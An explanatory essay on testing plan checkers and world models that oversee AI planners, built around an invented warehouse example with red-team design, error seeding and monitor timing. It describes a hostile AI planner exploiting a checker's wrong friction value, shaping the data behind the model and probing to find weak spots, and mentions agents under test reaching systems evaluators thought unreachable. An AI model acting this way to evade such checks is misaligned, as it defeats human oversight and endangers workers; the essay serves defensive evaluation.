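Agustín Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi Xuan, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, designed SafePlanBench to test a check that predicts what actions lead to. They explained the method in *Seeking funding to develop and evaluate a new benchmark*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. A language model translates instructions into PDDL, a formal language that describes the conditions each action requires and the effects it has. A conventional planning algorithm then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without breaking a safety constraint.

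Martinez Suñé built a generator for tasks in which a robot moves between rooms and picks up or drops objects, with adjustable numbers of objects, rooms and safety constraints. If one constraint were that two chemicals must never be in the same room, the planning algorithm would discard every plan that brings them together. But if the language model left one of the chemicals out of its description, the algorithm would not discard those plans. A correct planning algorithm is not enough in this design because the untrusted language model writes part of the world model.

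The two researchers intended to compare their method with language models that plan by themselves, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1, but the appeal and its updates contain no results. They report only that preliminary experiments suggested the method stays safe under "severe input perturbations and adversarial attacks". This wording suggests attacks through the instructions rather than a language model that deliberately writes a misleading description.

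Martinez Suñé has since merged the project into work that ARIA funds, and SafePlanBench is no longer its main focus. One result is a way to generate proof certificates for policies that a system has learned by reinforcement. He also proposed classifying safety constraints by their computational complexity, to predict which ones language models are most likely to break. (Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, introduced a different benchmark with nearly the same name, SafePlan-Bench.)

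*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports results for a similar check on robot plans. It gives each action a danger condition, which is a logical statement about the current state, and checks whether a plan triggers any of these conditions. Among 23 language models, the best planner failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4 per cent of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans on 28.3 per cent. A check like this is worth having even if no planner is hostile. However, it can't detect a danger for which nobody has written a condition, so the 28.3 per cent figure doesn't include such dangers.

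### Tests by a planner that tries to win

No published evaluation of these checks clearly includes a red team searching for plans that pass but still do harm.

| System | Published evidence | Planner trying to defeat the model |
|---|---|---|
| Greenlight | AWS's use of similar reasoning on its own cloud for more than a decade, and customers' plans to adopt the service | None known |
| Strands Box | AWS's own testing, including fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail | None known |
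| OpenShell's policy prover | Seven automated tests, and a sample policy in which the prover found both kinds of problem | None known |
| SafePlanBench | Preliminary experiments with "adversarial attacks" | Unclear |
| Danger conditions for robot plans | Rates of dangerous plans for 23 language models | None known |

In Greenlight and OpenShell, the logic already accounts for any call an agent might make, so this matters more for the translation of the rules, the enforcing code and the effects of permitted calls. A red team would test all three, because good results with ordinary agents are weak evidence about them.

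The red team would also need the same feedback as a real agent. In AWS's walkthrough of Strands Box, an agent that posts too many messages receives a refusal that names the rule. This helps an honest agent, which can then wait, but gives a hostile agent more information than a bare refusal would.

### Software flaws that nobody has found

The computers that agents use contain undiscovered flaws. An online discussion of Dalrymple's plan raised the question of whether a world model must include every such flaw, or whether it is enough to show that a proposed action is very unlikely to use one.

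A proof about a computer can fail if the computer has a flaw that the model lacks, which is the argument for including every flaw. But nobody could list them all. UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents* reports AWS's claim that another new tool found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects, an average of about 36 each. Many of these may be harmless, but they had survived in software that many people use and inspect.

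However, a model can cover flaws without listing them by assuming that an unverified program may do anything its permissions allow. The proof then relies only on the code and hardware that enforce those permissions. If they work correctly, a planner can't use a flaw in the unverified program to get past the limits. This is why the amount of trusted code in Strands Box matters. But the proof doesn't show whether the program uses its permissions well. If a flaw in the booking system can change a lorry's route, limiting the system's network access won't keep the lorry off a weak bridge.

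Showing that an action is very unlikely to use a flaw is harder than it sounds, because the probability depends on who chooses the action, as it did with errors in the map. Even if only one file in a million would trigger an unknown flaw in the booking system, a hostile planner that has found it can submit that file.

This approach can still work if the planner has few choices. Suppose the specification allows *k* plans and the modeller can show, before the planner chooses, that each has at most a probability *q* of triggering a flaw. The probability that at least one plan does so is then at most *kq*, even if the flaws are related. This limit holds even for a planner that knows every flaw, because it can choose a harmful plan only if one of the *k* plans is harmful.

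If *q* is one in a million and the firm accepts any of the eight shortest routes, the risk is at most eight in a million. If the firm accepts any order of the ten stops on a round, there are 3,628,800 acceptable plans, and the bound *kq* is about 3.6, which places no limit on the risk because a probability can't exceed 1.

One participant in the discussion doubted that reducing any simple property of an AI system's output, such as its complexity, would always make the system safer. A reduction extreme enough to guarantee safety would probably make the system useless. The participant also doubted that a system could help in ways nobody had considered and still be incapable of harm. The limit *kq* partly supports this view. Fewer choices reduce the risk only if *q* is small for every remaining plan, and companies buy agents for much more varied work than picking one of eight routes. A credible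 value of *q* is also hard to find because it depends on the flaws that testers missed.

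## A worked red-team test of a warehouse plan checker

A red-team test of a plan checker is easier to work out for a warehouse than for a cloud service, because a single physics formula can serve as the warehouse's world model. The warehouse below, its measurements and its test results are all invented.

### A checker with one wrong number

An AI planner routes robots through a building where people also work. The building has 1,000 stopping points, each beside a walkway. A robot's brakes take hold 0.5 metres before the walkway, and the safety specification is that the robot must come to rest before it gets there. The world model predicts the stopping distance as

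*d* = *v*²/(2*μg*),

where *v* is the robot's speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and *μ* is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the tyres grip the floor. Friction can slow a robot at a rate of at most *μg*, whatever the robot weighs, and anything that slows at a constant rate *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. Putting the two together gives the formula. The verifier accepts a plan if *d* is no more than 0.5 metres at every stop.

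The model uses *μ* = 0.6, the value for a dry floor, everywhere in the building. At 2 metres a second this gives a stopping distance of 0.34 metres, so the verifier accepts the plan with 16 centimetres to spare. But ten of the 1,000 stopping points are wet, and *μ* there is 0.3. A robot needs 0.68 metres to stop at these points, so it enters the walkway at about 1 metre a second and comes to rest 18 centimetres inside it.

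Real warehouses control the same quantities. ISO (2023), the international standards body, publishes safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing and certification company, says an earlier edition sorts areas of a site by clearance, speed and whether the truck's person detection is switched on. The example leaves out person detection, which would be a separate safeguard.

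Suppose every plan has one stop, from 2 metres a second. A planner that chooses stopping points at random picks a wet one in 1 per cent of its plans, and the checker wrongly accepts all of those. For a planner that looks for short routes, the share of plans wrongly accepted depends on where the water is. It is 30 per cent if rain comes in under the loading door, where 30 per cent of the short routes stop, and zero if a pipe drips in an aisle that no short route uses. A hostile planner that knows where the wet patches are can stop on one in every plan.

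A test would have to meet eight requirements to give the firm a fair chance of finding this error before a hostile planner exploited it.

1. Score the worst plans that anyone finds, instead of the model's average prediction error.
2. Give the red team the model, the rules and at least as much search as the deployed planner has.
3. Judge what happened by a reference that does not depend on the model.
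4. Report how many good plans the checker still accepts.
5. Plant known errors, to measure how good the red team is at finding them.
6. Repeat the test after each repair.
7. Keep the planner from shaping the data behind the model.
8. Test the monitor and the fallback controller together.

Several of these also appear in *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works on the safety of world models. The survey presents its test procedures as recommendations that are not yet established standards.

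### Bad plans accepted and good plans rejected

The warehouse model looks excellent if the firm tests it on random plans. It is exactly right at 990 stopping points and wrong by 34 centimetres at the other ten, so its average error is 3.4 millimetres. The same model has a different average error on plans from other planners.

| Planner | Average prediction error | Wrongly accepted plans |
|---|---|---|
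| Random | 3.4 mm | 1% |
| Short routes, with water by the loading door | 10 cm | 30% |
| Hostile, knows the wet patches | 34 cm | 100% |

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, gives a definition that makes this dependence explicit. It measures a model's risk as

*R* = average of *D*(*s*, *a*) over the situations and actions that occur in use,

where *D*(*s*, *a*) is the total variation distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the real ones when the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. The distance is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 if they have no outcome in common. In the warehouse it is 0 at every dry stop and 1 at every wet one, so *R* is 0.01 for the random planner and 1 for the hostile one.

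Wang and colleagues recommend a comparison closer to what the firm needs. Testers take a fixed set of plans that start from the same situation and evaluate each with both the world model and an independent reference. They count the plans that the model wrongly classifies as safe and those it wrongly classifies as unsafe. They also report how much worse the model's top-ranked plan is than the best plan according to the reference.

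The fixed set is the weak point if the planner may be hostile. A set of 100 random plans from the warehouse has a 37 per cent chance of containing no wet stop, so a red team should choose its plans deliberately. Someone who had walked round the building after rain could submit ten plans with wet stops and show that the checker accepts them all.

Safe plans that the model wrongly classifies as unsafe matter too, because a checker could avoid accepting bad plans by rejecting every plan. Wang and colleagues make the same point about a robot that avoids collisions by stopping every task. The firm should report that the checker accepts all 990 good stops and all ten bad ones, since a repair will probably change both figures. It should also report the results for the three planners separately. A red team's success rate of 100 per cent doesn't mean that every robot will skid in ordinary use, and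 averaging it with the random planner's 1 per cent would misrepresent both results.

### What to give the red team

A red team that can read the world model will notice that friction has the same value everywhere, and will look for slippery patches of floor. Without access to the model, the team might spend its time testing shelf positions that the model records correctly.

The verifier accepts any speed at which the predicted stopping distance is at most 0.5 metres, which on a dry floor means up to 2.4 metres a second. At 2 metres a second, a robot stops in time on any floor with a *μ* of at least 0.41, so the 16 centimetres to spare also cover a good deal of dust and damp. At 2.4, *μ* has to be at least 0.59, and a robot on a slightly dusty floor with *μ* = 0.55 would end up in the walkway. The safety margin therefore depends on the speed the planner chooses, and testing only the usual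 speed would have made it look like a fixed property of the building.

The amount of search matters most when errors are rare. Suppose the firm dries nine of the ten wet patches. A red team that can try 300 of the 1,000 stopping points will miss the remaining patch 70 per cent of the time, but a planner that can try all 1,000 is certain to find it. Tian and colleagues test planners at their usual search budget, which makes sense for planners with no hostile aim. But their longer searches on Wall ended in failure more often, so a test with too small a budget could miss many failures.

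Parmar sorts attackers by what they can reach and what they know. Some can see all of the model's internals, some can only query it, and some can only affect its sensors. Others work inside the organisation or upstream in its supply chain and can alter the training data. The firm must decide which of these its planner most resembles. If the firm isn't sure, it should give the red team the greater access, because a red team with too little access can make a weak checker look strong.

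The firm also has to keep the test from doing harm, especially if an AI system plays the hostile planner. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems that their evaluators had assumed they couldn't reach. Assumptions about what a test can affect are themselves a small world model, and someone should check them before the test begins.

### A reference that does not share the model's mistake

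The firm could run the red team's plans in a simulator, but if the simulator also uses *μ* = 0.6, it will give the same result as the checker on all 1,000 stopping points. Although this agreement would look like strong evidence, it would add nothing to what the checker already showed.

Wang and colleagues call the source that determines whether a plan was safe the evaluation oracle, and ask testers to name it and say which parts of reality it leaves out. They discuss the usual candidates. Real-world tests use instruments to record events directly, but they are expensive and seldom cover rare dangers. A detailed simulator can replay the same moment with a different action, but may have the same gaps as the model under test. Expert judges understand context but disagree with one another. An AI judge is cheap, but it is another model that needs testing.

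The best reference in the warehouse is a physical test with a real robot on a closed walkway. The testers would drive the robot at 2 metres a second towards each stopping point the red team had chosen and use a tape measure to record where it came to rest. Wang and colleagues advise starting with recordings and simulation before moving to restricted physical tests, with clear rules for when a person takes over. Even a physical test has gaps, because a run on a quiet day doesn't show what the floor is like after a pallet of milk has fallen over.

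### Twenty planted errors

If the red team searches for a week and finds nothing, the checker may be good, or the red team may have missed its flaws. To tell which, the firm can plant errors and count how many the red team finds. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. They took the idea from an American air-defence system that displayed artificial aircraft on radar screens to keep the operators awake and measure their performance.

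The firm gives the red team a copy of the world model with 20 planted errors, such as an entry that places a shelf 40 centimetres further from the walkway than it really is. The people who choose the errors take no part in the search, and the copy never controls a robot. The red team finds 18 of the 20, along with nine real errors. If it finds real errors as easily as planted ones, those nine are about 90 per cent of the real errors, and roughly one is left.

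Twenty is a small sample, though. A red team that finds 18 out of 20 could have a true success rate from 68 to 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At 68 per cent, the nine errors it found would be nine of about 13, with about four still unfound.

The larger problem is that the planted errors may not resemble the real ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that error seeding assumes both kinds are equally hard to find, and asks how anyone could ensure this for a neural network that interprets images. The warehouse has the same problem in a milder form. Measuring a misplaced shelf reveals the error immediately, but checking a floor on a dry day doesn't reveal that it gets wet after rain. The result also applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If all 20 are misplaced shelves, finding 18 is very little evidence of whether the red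 team would notice that two robots can arrive at the same stopping point at the same time.

Researchers who audit language models use the same method and have to make their planted faults hard to find. *AuditBench* (2026) trains models to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them when asked. It also describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a planted objective. The warehouse firm could grade its planted errors by difficulty and report the score for each grade, since results on the hardest errors are the best guide to the gaps a capable planner might find.

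### What 300 clean trials show

The firm might prefer a simpler test without a red team. It picks 300 plans at random, drives them, and sees no robot enter a walkway. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence,

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

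or just under 1 per cent. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general form, 1 − *α*^(1/*n*) for *n* trials and an error probability of *α*. Medical researchers use a shortcut for the 95 per cent limit, 3/*n*, which here gives exactly 1 per cent.

The true rate in the warehouse is 1 per cent, and a test would still find no failures about one time in 20. A clean result is valid evidence about the random planner only if the firm fixes the number of trials beforehand and the testers notice failures when they occur. The formula is invalid if the testers look at the results as they come in and decide when to stop. Failures can also be easy to miss, since a robot that slides 18 centimetres into an empty walkway at night may leave no record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking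 how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

The 300 trials show that at most about 1 per cent of random stops are bad. They put no limit on how often a hostile planner that knows the floor will make a bad stop, because it can make the same one every day.

More testing could give a limit in a building this small. If the firm tried each of the 1,000 stopping points once and found no failure, no planner could exploit a permanent wet patch, whatever it knew. But exhaustive testing rarely replaces a proof, because floors change and there are too many combinations of conditions to test. Covering 20 speeds and every hour of the day at each point would take 480,000 trials, and these still wouldn't include two robots at once.

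A failed search by the red team is evidence about whether an error exists, not about how often a random plan meets it. Suppose the firm starts out thinking it equally likely that the model does or doesn't contain an error of the planted kind. If a red team that finds 90 per cent of such errors reports nothing, the probability that one exists falls to 9 per cent. With a success rate of 68 per cent, it falls only to 24 per cent. These figures don't depend on what the planner wants, but they do depend on the red team's success rate with planted errors, so a firm that hasn't measured that rate can't calculate them.

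### What it costs to assume a wet floor everywhere

The red team reports the wet patches, and the firm has to repair the checker. The smallest repair is to mark the ten patches in the model and change nothing else. This barely reduces speed, but it fails as soon as an eleventh patch appears.

A safer repair is to use *μ* = 0.3 for the whole building. The predicted stopping distance at 2 metres a second becomes 0.68 metres, so the checker rejects all ten dangerous stops, but also the 990 safe ones. The warehouse comes to a standstill unless the planner can change the speed, in which case it resubmits its plans with the robots arriving at 1.7 metres a second, and the checker accepts them. The table gives the highest speed at which a robot can stop within 0.5 metres for several values of *μ*. The last column shows how much longer each stop takes than at 2 metres a second if the robot slows down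 only for the last three metres before it brakes.

| Lowest friction assumed (*μ*) | Highest accepted speed | Extra time per stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (dry) | 2.4 m/s | None |
| 0.3 (wet) | 1.7 m/s | 0.25 s |
| 0.15 (oily) | 1.2 m/s | 1.0 s |
| 0.05 (icy) | 0.7 m/s | 2.8 s |

A delay of a quarter of a second adds less than 1 per cent to a 30-second trip. If the firm had instead limited speed to 1.7 metres a second on the whole route, the same trip would take about 18 per cent longer. How much a precaution hinders good plans depends heavily on where the firm applies it, which is another reason to report the good plans that a repair rejects or delays.

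The firm should then run the test again with a fresh search. The Go programs also stopped the attacks that had prompted each repair, but lost to adversaries trained after it. In the warehouse, a new search might find a case where a forklift leaks oil. At 1.7 metres a second and *μ* = 0.15, a robot needs almost a metre to stop, so it would stop further inside the walkway than in the original case. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases plus any dangers discovered since, and deciding what counts as a pass before seeing the results. Someone who has just paid for a repair has a motive to judge the results leniently.

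Lowering *μ* makes the checker safer, but the model would cover every possible floor condition only if *μ* were a true lower limit on friction. The firm would have to establish that limit by controlling the building, for example by banning leaking vehicles and closing aisles after a spill. The red team would then try to find a spot where friction is below the limit.

A less restrictive approach is to become cautious only when the model has recently been wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter for robots that compares each predicted state with what the robot then observes. The filter uses the errors to decide how wide a range of possible states to consider, and judges safety by the worst state in that range. In the warehouse, a similar filter could allow 2 metres a second on dry days and reduce the limit after a skid. This would suit accidental errors that recur. It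 would be weaker against a hostile planner, because the planner chooses where robots stop and therefore which errors the filter can measure. After a month of stops on dry floor, the filter would still allow 2 metres a second on a wet patch that no robot had visited.

### Data that the planner can influence

The same problem affects the world model if the firm estimates friction from the robots' braking records. Suppose people used to drive the robots and slowed to 1 metre a second wherever the floor was wet. The records would then show stopping distances of 17 centimetres on wet floor and 34 on dry. A model that learned only this pattern would predict that water shortens stopping distances.

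Zou distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions, and argues that safety claims need the second. The records are correct and predict future trips well as long as the drivers keep slowing down, but they become misleading when a planner sends a robot over the wet patch at full speed.

A hostile planner could keep the model wrong without falsifying anything. It chooses where the robots brake, so it could avoid braking on the wet patches while the firm collected data. In Parmar's scheme, this resembles the position of an insider, who can do lasting damage through access to the training data.

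The firm can reduce this influence by letting someone else choose the measurements. A cleaner with a friction meter could visit 20 stopping points a day from a random list that the planner doesn't see. Wang and colleagues also recommend keeping new data in a separate, versioned store until somebody has checked where it came from and whether it agrees with the other sensors. They recommend keeping the previous model too, so the firm can go back to it. They add that authentic data can still be incomplete or out of date. For example, a separate store would not help if every record in it came from a dry floor.

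### An alarm that arrives too late

The robots have a monitor that raises an alarm if a robot's position differs from the prediction by 2 centimetres. On a wet patch the robot slows only half as fast as the model predicts, so the alarm sounds 0.12 seconds after the brakes take hold. By then the robot has travelled 21 centimetres and is still moving at about 1.7 metres a second. It needs another 47 centimetres to stop but has only 29. The fallback controller's only response is to brake hard, which the robot is already doing.

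The monitor would pass a test of whether it detects a wet floor. Wang and colleagues call detection without a timely response "diagnostic evidence, not protection evidence". They suggest measuring the time from the start of the danger to the alarm and the time from the alarm until the response takes effect.

A sensor that detects water ahead of the robot could give an earlier warning. Suppose it needs 0.1 seconds to raise the alarm, and the fallback controller needs 0.2 seconds to apply the brakes. The robot covers 0.6 metres in that time and then needs 0.68 metres to stop on the wet floor, so the sensor has to detect the water when the robot is at least 1.28 metres from the walkway. If it detects the water at 1 metre, the robot ends up 28 centimetres inside the walkway, even though the alarm and the brakes each worked as specified and would have passed separate tests. A combined test should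 also include a blocked sensor, a late alarm and a fallback controller that fails to respond.

The monitor also needs its own evidence about the world. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) studied safety filters that use a learned world model to predict danger. In an unfamiliar situation, the model predicted that a robot would jump from the edge of failure to a safe state, which no real robot could do. Filters trained on such predictions can miss even known kinds of failure. A warehouse monitor that calculated safe speeds from the checker's *μ* of 0.6 would likewise approve whatever the checker approved. A water sensor is better because it can detect water on the floor even when the model is wrong.

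### Objections to testing a world model this way

Testers can check where a robot stopped with a tape measure, but many plans that people would like to check have no such reference. If an AI system proposes a new way to run a hospital, any harm may take years to appear, and nobody can rerun those years with the old system. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that instruments can miss delayed damage and that it may be unsafe to carry out the alternatives for comparison. This is a serious limit on red-teaming and an equally serious one on the plan checker, because people who cannot tell what a plan did also cannot tell whether the world model predicted it correctly. Planted errors still help, because the testers know the right answer to a question they have altered themselves. These errors can be used to test whether the red team finds mistakes of a known kind, but not to identify the mistakes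 the model already contained.

Another objection is that a future planner may search better than any red team. ARIA's first director made a related complaint that red-teamers cannot try everything, which matters more when the planner is more capable than they are. No test result can remove this difficulty, but the firm can partly compensate by giving the red team advantages the planner lacks, such as the cleaners' log of spills. It can also repeat the test with increasing amounts of search. If the red team is still finding new errors at the largest search budget, a stronger planner would find more. If it stopped finding them at a much smaller budget, the result is more reassuring, although a different method might still succeed, as it did in Go. Either way, a new planner requires a new test, whereas a true lower limit on friction would hold for any planner.

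The hostile planner in the example knows where the floor is wet, but a real one might not. Without that knowledge, it can do no better than the random planner, at 1 per cent. It can learn where the wet patches are if it sees where the robots come to rest. A planner that tried a new stopping point on every trip would reach its first wet patch after 91 trips on average and could use that patch from then on. The firm's records would show the same skid, so the firm could mop the floor if somebody was checking them. The practical solution is to use two red teams, one with a map of the wet patches and one without. If only the team with the map succeeds, the checker's safety depends on the planner not knowing where the floor is wet. The firm then knows what it has to keep secret and how quickly it must respond to a skid.

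Finally, a checker that assumes the worst case may reject so many plans that nobody wants to use it. Wang and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can also prevent a system from collecting the data that would show which of its worst-case assumptions are wrong. In the warehouse, this objection is weak for water, where caution adds a quarter of a second per stop, and stronger for ice, where it adds 2.8 seconds. A firm with an icy floor would probably do better to heat the building than to slow down every robot.
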